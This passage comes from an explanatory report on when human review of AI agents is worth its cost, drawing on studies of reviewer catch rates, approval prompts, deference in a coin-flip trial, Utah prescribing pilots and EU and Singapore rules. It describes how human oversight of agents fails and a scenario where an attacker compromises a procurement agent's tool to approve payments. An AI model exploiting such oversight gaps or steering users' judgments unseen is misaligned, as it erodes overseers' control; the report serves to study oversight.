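Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have caught the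 rest by looking longer.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the finding holds up, a single good result may make a supervisor less careful again.

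An earlier study, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved systems that gave advice or made predictions, so they provide little evidence about supervising a long series of actions.

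### Prompts that help people notice

Hossain and colleagues tried to improve the approval prompt. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
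|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 56.7 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 67.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

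In the auditor example, the reviewer would read in the summary that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The summary would link to the steps that supported this, and the reviewer would decide whether the attachment broke the user's restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The benefit of the summary over the full log is uncertain, at about 8 percentage points after adjustment, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The summary did not help people catch violations that depended on a link across several steps, and they approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

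Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45 percent of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People check more carefully when they expect to find something. Harmful requests are rare in most real work, so even with a better prompt, people would probably stop fewer than 76 percent of them there.

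One remedy is to group suspicious cases together. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that ranks emails users have reported as possible fraud and explains each verdict. Analysts who worked with it were 77 percent more accurate than a control group, and both the ranking and the explanations made them more efficient. Microsoft ran this trial on its own product, and the analysts were judging emails, not supervising an agent's actions. A payment agent could similarly put invoices with new bank details at the top of the clerk's list.

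Another remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code shows 84 percent fewer prompts when it approves actions automatically inside a sandbox. This is only as safe as the sandbox's settings. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested narrower permissions with 16 people. Only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In the new design, "Always Allow" covered a limited set of actions instead of everything a tool could do. For the clerk, this would be like a standing permission to pay one supplier up to €5,000 into its existing account, which would give away much less if she clicked without thinking.

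Some designs for overseeing agents help in one respect and do harm in another. Hossain and colleagues report that an interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster but also gave them more false confidence. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants worked with sites designed to manipulate users. They did eight web tasks themselves and watched a recording of an agent doing eight more, where letting the recording play on counted as approval. Hossain and colleagues say this oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

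### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts and 39 percent of plans, which might mean that people review plans better. There are good reasons to think they would. A plan explains what the agent is trying to do, so the user can compare it with what she wants. There are also far fewer plans than commands, and a plan is easy to change before the work has started. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* adds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers much more information than the usual prompt to approve a command.

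But a rejection rate does not show how many errors people catch. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of commands, almost the same share as someone who approves everything without reading it. Users probably rejected many sound plans because they wanted to adjust them, or because the plan made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic's figures also don't show how many bad plans users accepted. To find out how many errors people catch, researchers would have to plant flawed plans as well as dangerous commands and count how many of each people stopped.

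Even a perfect review of a plan would miss errors in carrying it out. A clerk could rightly approve a plan to pay every invoice due this week, and one of those invoices could still list a fraudster's bank details. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were also errors in execution, since the participants wanted the function the agent had set out to write. Reviewing plans makes most sense alongside automatic checks on individual actions and some test of the result.

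How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on whether she has her own view of the work. Anthropic's study of coding sessions, in which people made most of the planning decisions, found that users who knew the subject well recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Someone who does not know what a good plan looks like may reject few plans, or the wrong ones.

### Choices without a wrong answer

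According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people who use agents for expert work usually assume that they still make the important decisions. They assume that the agent runs the numbers while they decide what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

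Fifty analysts used Claude Code to study an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For instance, they could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

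The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This is deference, which differs from missing an error. An analyst who measured yield per hectare had made a reasonable choice, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found nothing wrong with it. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have made the opposite choice and defended it. Turner (2026) notes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while resting on decisions its author barely considered.

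These choices also affected the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four method choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided which recommendation the agent would favour. This had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

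KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, gives some idea of how this happened. In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion to abandon, but those who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. Some may have switched because they found its argument convincing, which is a good reason. The trial cannot distinguish persuasion from going along, but the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

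People defer without AI too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued homes after seeing listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

People may defer less in other settings, since Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent to argue for one side, used a single task with synthetic data, and recruited analysts who knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. However, even without instructions to favour anything, Claude chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many analysts deferred to the same model, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

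The analysts may still have gained from the agent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6 percent of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is much weaker than the main result because the coin decided what an agent favoured, not who had one. Still, an agent could reduce a person's mistakes while making her choices for her.

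### What people add besides catching errors

A catch rate measures how often someone stops an action that breaks a standard, but people also decide what the standard should be. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* points out that supervision lets people contribute context, preferences and expertise, and respond when requirements change. The clerk may know that the finance director promised over the phone to pay one supplier early, or that another supplier is about to go out of business. If she changes the payment run for either reason, she has not caught an error in the usual sense, and the catch rates in the experiments above would not include her change.

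In a related example from Baum and colleagues, a self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake, merge or give way, and still ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Human employees pick up such priorities through training and conversation, and a manager can check whether they have understood. An agent has no such training, which is one reason Baum and colleagues want people to write its rules beforehand.

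Someone with authority is also needed to approve exceptions, such as a payment above the limit that an automatic check has blocked. And a person who will have to explain the work needs to know how the agent did it. Drawing on interviews with 17 scientists, the research institute Ai2 argues in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) that a researcher who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the results.

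These are good reasons to involve a person, but not to ask her to approve everything. The analysts in the coin-flip trial had expertise and authority, and they still let the agent make most of the choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best case for each option, but they have not tested whether this works. Under the first approach, the invoice agent would ask the clerk which suppliers should wait if cash runs short, and then show her a ranking to approve.

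## When human review is worth its cost

If a company pays its suppliers through an agent, a clerk's approval is worth having only when she prevents more loss than her reviews cost. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that goes through, and c the cost of reviewing one action, including the delay. An average review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so review pays when

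p × d × L > c, or equivalently, L > c / (p × d).

L is the company's total loss from an error, including money it cannot recover, staff time spent on repairs, lost customers and any compensation it legally owes. Harm to other people counts only if the company has to pay for it. A company may therefore sensibly skip a review that would be worthwhile if everyone's losses counted.

### A worked example

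Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of an agent's actions are wrong and that each review costs $3, which covers two minutes of a clerk's time at $60 an hour plus $1 for the delay. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. If a clerk catches errors at the same rate, the company pays for about 736 reviews for every error stopped, so review is worth its cost once an error costs more than about $2,200.

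Human review is worth much less when an automatic check examines every action first. In the experiment, the testers stopped only 6 commands that the check had missed, so the reviewer catches an additional 0.57 percent of errors. The company would pay for about 17,500 reviews to stop one more error, and review would be worth its cost only if an error cost more than about $53,000. If a wrong payment costs $4,200, each review prevents an average of $5.70 in losses without the check and 24 cents with it.

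Even if the assumptions are right, $53,000 is a rough estimate. It rests on only six catches, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about $24,000 to $140,000. Six is also fewer than expected, since people would have stopped about 16 commands if they had caught 13.6 percent of the 116 that the check missed. The commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to spot too. A clerk who phones the supplier might catch more than one who reads the same text as the software, because the call gives her information that the software lacks.

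The threshold is inversely proportional to both p and d. The table keeps the assumed $3 and shows how large a loss must be before review pays. The last column uses the catch rate from the best approval prompt Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Share of actions that are wrong (assumed) | Reviewer adds 0.57 percent, behind a check | Reviewer catches 13.6 percent | Reviewer catches 75.8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
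| 0.1 percent | $530,000 | $22,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 percent | $53,000 | $2,200 | $400 |
| 10 percent | $5,300 | $220 | $40 |

The catch rate can also fall as the reviewer works. Among Anthropic's testers, it fell from about 17 to 5 percent. With p at 1 percent, that decline raises the threshold from about $1,800 to $6,000. A manager who asks the clerk to approve more payments may therefore make each approval less valuable.

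An average error rate can hide large differences between actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and 5 of those are among the 50 sent to changed bank details. For those 50, the error rate p is 10 percent, and review is worth its cost above about $220. For the other 950, p is about 0.5 percent, and the threshold is about $4,200. The company does better if the clerk reads the 50 carefully and skips most of the rest.

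### The cost of blocking correct actions

Reviewers also stop actions that were fine. If f is the share of correct actions that a reviewer blocks and B is the cost of each such mistake, review pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

When 99 actions in 100 are correct, even a small f adds up. With Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, people also stopped 14.2 percent of the harmless requests. If a wrongly held payment costs $20 in phone calls and late fees, these mistakes add $2.81 to the average cost of a review, nearly as much as the review itself costs, and raise the threshold from about $400 to $770.

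That is still better than the basic prompt, where people blocked 8.3 percent of harmless requests and caught 45 percent of unsafe ones. Under the same assumptions, the threshold for the basic prompt is about $1,030. The ranking could change if false alarms were much more expensive. An agent that disconnects a server during a cyberattack may do more good in the first minute than a reviewer could by preventing an occasional mistaken shutdown.

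### Using a sample to learn the error rate

A company that has just started using an agent does not know p. Early reviews help it estimate p, and it can use that estimate for every later action, so these reviews may be worthwhile even when they cost more than the errors they stop.

Utah is using review this way in medicine. In a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system is therefore an autonomous actor from the 101st patient onwards, though a physician who finds a mistake can still contact the patient.

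A record with no errors puts an upper bound on the true error rate, and the bound falls as the number of cases grows. If the true error rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 100 prescriptions with no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 3 percent, and after 500 it is 0.6 percent. A single error among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.9 percent.

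The bound assumes that the physicians catch every error. If they catch only a share d, the bound after n cases with no reported errors is 3/(n × d). If they catch half, 500 such cases would rule out only error rates above 1.2 percent. It therefore matters who reviews the cases. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the bound would fall from 1.2 percent after the first group to 0.24 percent after both. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in its first five months. But the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own,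 and the state has since started an independent review.

Rare, severe errors can easily escape this kind of testing. If one prescription in 10,000 is dangerous, there is a 95 percent chance that the first 500 will include none. If each dangerous prescription causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $100 per prescription, so a $3 review would be worth its cost even if the physician caught only 4 percent of the dangerous ones. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prescriptions with no dangerous ones among them, and the state's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only twelve months.

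Checking a weekly sample can show that an agent has become worse in general, but it is unlikely to stop a particular dangerous error. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If a faulty update made 5 percent of prescriptions wrong, she would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one bad prescription in the first week and a 95 percent chance within three weeks. If only one prescription that week were dangerous, she would probably miss it. Even 500 cases without an error, all from one model and one group of patients, are weak evidence about a different model or group.

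Nolla Health's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which keeps L low whatever the error rate. That restriction probably protects patients from rare disasters better than the sampling does.

### How scarce human attention has become

Review takes time, and how much that matters depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. Anthropic's staff work with unusually many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organisation. It explains that Wilmers and colleagues added together the hours of agents working in parallel, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee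 works 40 hours a week.

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Human attention is therefore the bottleneck for the agents' output, as Wilmers and colleagues conclude, but this does not show that the company reviews too much. An agent may be waiting for a new instruction rather than a review, or its user may be at lunch. An idle agent also costs very little compared with an idle employee. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

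Hochstein also reports the study's estimates that an employee reading 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read everything a week of agent use produces in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is more than ten working weeks. A sensible review would take less time, because nobody has to read every intermediate step to judge a result, but engineers can't supervise agents by reading everything they produce.

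Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. The study calls this "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building tools to monitor them. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive Claude sessions, which is not necessarily its share of employees' working time. The estimate comes from an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

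Some of this effort goes into deciding which requests deserve a person's attention. One engineer complained that agents ask about trivial matters and emergencies with the same urgency, and employees have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests. If it works, such sorting saves the reviewer time and sends her the cases where p and L are high, but she may never see an important case that is sorted wrongly.

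Wilmers and colleagues also compared code written by agents with code written by people, matching it by author, month and part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often coworkers later deleted or reversed it, which suggests that agents make errors no more often than the staff do on such work. But Anthropic sells these agents and has not published the data. Its staff are also better able than most people to notice when an agent makes a mistake.

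### When code outgrows its reviewers

At another software company, review did not keep up with output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

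| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| With an automated review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. Most of the additional reviews were these silent approvals. A good change may need no comment, but the pattern suggests that reviewers were spreading the same amount of attention over more code.

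Code quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The human reviews that disappeared may have been preventing little loss, either because people caught few errors or because the automated reviewers caught the same ones. That would fit Anthropic's experiment, where people added little to the automatic check.

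However, He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects that nobody has fixed yet, service failures, and code that becomes harder to maintain. Lost reviews would matter most for rare and expensive failures, and a stable rate of reversals is little evidence that those failures haven't increased. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the company could do without many routine reviews, but weak evidence that it could stop reviewing its riskiest changes. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

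Human review also slowed the work. After the order to double output, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to completion, even after accounting for their size. How much that delay matters depends on how much the company gains by releasing the change sooner.

Across the industry, the gain from all this extra code looks modest so far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but notes that this does not show how much more usable software there is. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers and found that, with all the AI tools they studied, developers saved 180 percent more code changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30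 percent more software.

These percentages cover slightly different tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The comparison is cleaner for agents that work alongside a developer, and the pattern is the same. These agents led to 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases.

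Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. Suppose code and human effort carry equal weight at one stage and both start at 1, with output equal to (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

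Dropping human review to release more software would remove only part of the bottleneck, because people would still have to test the product, decide what customers want and prepare the launch. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps were appearing in the main app stores, with no increase in total use. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or have yet to find an audience. If they are poor, the economy loses very little when a reviewer delays one.

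### An economic model of autonomy

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare an economy where AI can work autonomously with one where it can only advise. In their model, people have equal time but different amounts of knowledge. They work on projects whose problems vary in difficulty, and a project produces output only if someone knows enough to solve its problem. Anyone who is stuck can ask for help, which uses the helper's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and the exceptions to the most knowledgeable.

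In the model, AI turns computing power into any number of agents, all with the same fixed level of knowledge. Computing power is abundant compared with human time. All agents can give advice, but only autonomous ones can also do routine work. Who gains depends on whether the agents are autonomous and how much they know.

| Kind of AI | The least knowledgeable people | The most knowledgeable people |
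|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with the knowledge of a routine worker | Lose, because agents compete with them and the best experts move to supporting agents | Gain, because agents do routine work for them cheaply |
| Autonomous, with the knowledge of an expert | Gain, because agents help them solve hard problems | Gain, because advanced agents do their routine work |
| Only advises | Gain the most, because they get help without competition | Do less well than with autonomous AI, because it competes with their advice and does no routine work |

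In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is higher with autonomous AI because autonomous agents can also advise, so a ban on autonomy takes away an option. They conclude that regulators who restrict autonomy face a trade-off between output and equality.

The model supports autonomy less strongly than this may suggest, because an agent that can't solve a problem produces nothing, whereas a real agent could cause a loss by paying a fraudster. With a realistic L, the ranking on output could reverse if autonomous agents made enough expensive mistakes. Autonomy also leaves work for people in the model. When agents have only as much knowledge as routine workers, human experts spend their time on the problems the agents can't solve. This resembles an invoice agent that pays ordinary bills and asks the clerk about odd ones, provided that it can detect when it is stuck.

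### Cheaper agents and larger stakes

As agents become cheaper, companies will use more of them, but their reviewers will still have the same number of hours. Suppose the clerk has time for 200 careful reviews a day. If the agent makes 200 payments, she can review them all for $3 each. If it makes 2,000, reviewing one payment means skipping another. The cost of a review is then the loss she would have prevented by checking the skipped payment most worth reviewing, which may be far more than $3. So the threshold can rise even if her wage does not, and a growing share of actions will take effect without review.

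Better agents also make review less worthwhile if they make fewer mistakes, but p may not fall as fast as benchmark scores suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees start tackling harder problems as soon as a new model is available. If other users do the same, an agent could improve greatly at any fixed task and still fail about as often at the tasks people give it.

Review is worth more when more is at stake. If an agent's error rate falls to a tenth but the company lets it make payments ten times as large, the expected loss, p × L, stays the same, and checking is worth as much as before. People are giving agents longer tasks, so more depends on each result, but they need not approve each step. Approving 300 file edits at $3 each would cost $900, while an hour's review of the finished change might cost $100. If 5 percent of such changes had a serious defect and the reviewer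 caught 39 percent of them, as people did with the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the hour would pay for itself whenever a defect cost more than about $5,100. The review costs and the 5 percent defect rate are assumptions, and reviewers might catch fewer defects in a large change than in a short exercise.

High stakes also do not make a hurried review worthwhile. Suppose one action in 100,000 would cause a loss of $10 million. If human review caught an additional 0.57 percent of these errors, as it did behind Anthropic's check, each review would prevent an average loss of 57 cents, so it would not be worth even $3. If the reviewer had the relevant facts and enough time to catch 76 percent of them, a review would be worth up to $76. The company would do better to pay for a few slow reviews of its most dangerous actions than for quick reviews of every action. It should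 also compare the cost of those slow reviews with the cost of reducing the potential loss, for example by capping payments or holding money for a day before it goes to a new account.

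## Legal, insurance and contract reasons to keep a person in charge

A company may have to pay for human review even when the review costs more than it saves, because a regulator, professional body, insurer or business partner can require it before anything has gone wrong. How much protection this requirement gives depends partly on whether they would accept a nominal reviewer, someone who formally approves the agent's work but does not check it or has no real power to refuse.

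### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider, roughly the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do, including monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A company that breaches either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

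Neither article requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop may be enough. The rules are stricter for biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people should verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

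A company would breach Article 26 if its reviewer had no training or could not overrule the agent. The case is less clear when a trained clerk has a stop button but approves nearly everything, because the articles set no minimum share of errors that she must catch. Anthropic's testers all had the power to reject the planted commands but missed most of them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. Telling the clerk about the bias will not help much if she still has 200 approvals to get through that day.

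Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Some companies may have hired or trained reviewers in preparation, but the Act does not yet require anyone to keep one.

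Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from the rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The rule rarely matters for an agent that pays other companies' invoices.

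### Which agents the Act covers

Articles 14 and 26 would probably not apply to the invoice agent even after 2027. Apart from AI in regulated products, a system is high-risk under the Act only if its intended purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list doesn't include paying suppliers, but it does include ranking job applicants, so the company would take on the oversight duties if it gave the agent that job too.

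A large possible loss does not by itself make a system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is not high-risk, while one that assesses individuals' creditworthiness can be. An agent could therefore make a ruinous loan to a large company even though Article 14 required no one to make the agent easy to oversee.

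Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list either, because the European Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what the system is for. A system may qualify for an exemption if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Human involvement can help a provider show this, but requiring a reviewer is not enough by itself, so companies have one less reason to hire a nominal reviewer. A company also cannot avoid the duties by splitting a decision among several agents, because the draft treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

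General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the high-risk list depends on the use the provider intends. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the user decides what to do with a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, so the tool is not high-risk just because somebody could use it to screen applicants. A user who does put it to a high-risk use may take on the provider's obligations.

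The European Commission's draft would narrow this gap. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft would treat those uses as intended. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted them. But if a provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials and a customer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the customer could owe the design duties of Article 14 for software it did not design and may be unable to change.

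The guidelines are a consultation draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so providers of general-purpose agents may not know for years which of their products count.

### Guidance written for agents

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed the field and found only one formal governance framework written specifically for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published that framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine.

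IMDA says that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, but it accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes "impractical at scale". It recommends that companies define checkpoints for human approval of high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints. Between checkpoints, software should monitor for anomalies and alert someone.

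IMDA's advice on reviewers is more demanding than the text of the AI Act. It wants approval requests to be short and to give the relevant context, and it suggests letting people edit a complex plan before approving it. It also tells companies to train reviewers to recognise common failures and to audit regularly whether their oversight is effective. An audit that only checked that each payment had an approval would miss a clerk who approved everything unread. A better audit would test whether she catches errors by planting harmless ones, as Anthropic did.

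Security agencies took a more cautious line in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with CISA and the NSA, the American agencies for cybersecurity and signals intelligence, and with agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and preventing them from taking any high-impact action without prior human approval. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

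One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice agent example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. A reviewer would help only if she looked beyond the agent's account of the payment, for example by phoning the supplier. The agencies therefore put at least as much weight on narrow permissions as on approval.

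Singapore's framework and the joint guidance both let the deployer decide which actions need approval. A company could class every payment as high-impact, or only those above €10,000. IMDA describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. Under the joint guidance, people, not the agent, must choose the approval points. This partly answers Feng and colleagues' worry that an agent may not know when to ask.

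The joint guidance also allows autonomy to grow. The agencies recommend starting agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, expanding their access and independence as evaluations justify it, and reducing both after failures. Other official advice varies, even within Australia. The country's Digital Transformation Agency lets government bodies choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, as long as people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. In August, commenting on an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor agents' actions.

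This guidance carries no penalty of its own, but it may matter after an accident, because a court or insurer could ask why a company ignored well-known advice from its government.

### Work that needs a licensed signature

In some professions, a person must sign the work even if someone else or an AI agent prepared it. Licensing bodies test people's competence before they practise and can later end their careers, but an agent has no licence for them to revoke.

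In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules requires a lawyer to sign every filing made for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the amount of checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers may not hand over their professional judgement to the tool.

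Auditors may use software to examine every transaction in a company's ledger, but the software cannot sign the audit report. In Britain, the senior auditor responsible signs it in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, the firm signs it and must separately disclose the name of the partner in charge. Investors and lenders who have never met the auditor rely on the report, and the signature shows them who vouches for it.

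American federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for many drugs. Regulators have made a few exceptions to the rule that a clinician must make the decision. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. The Utah pilots of AI prescribing go further because the system's decision leads directly to treatment. In both cases, regulators approved a single narrow task, and the approval does not cover a general-purpose medical agent.

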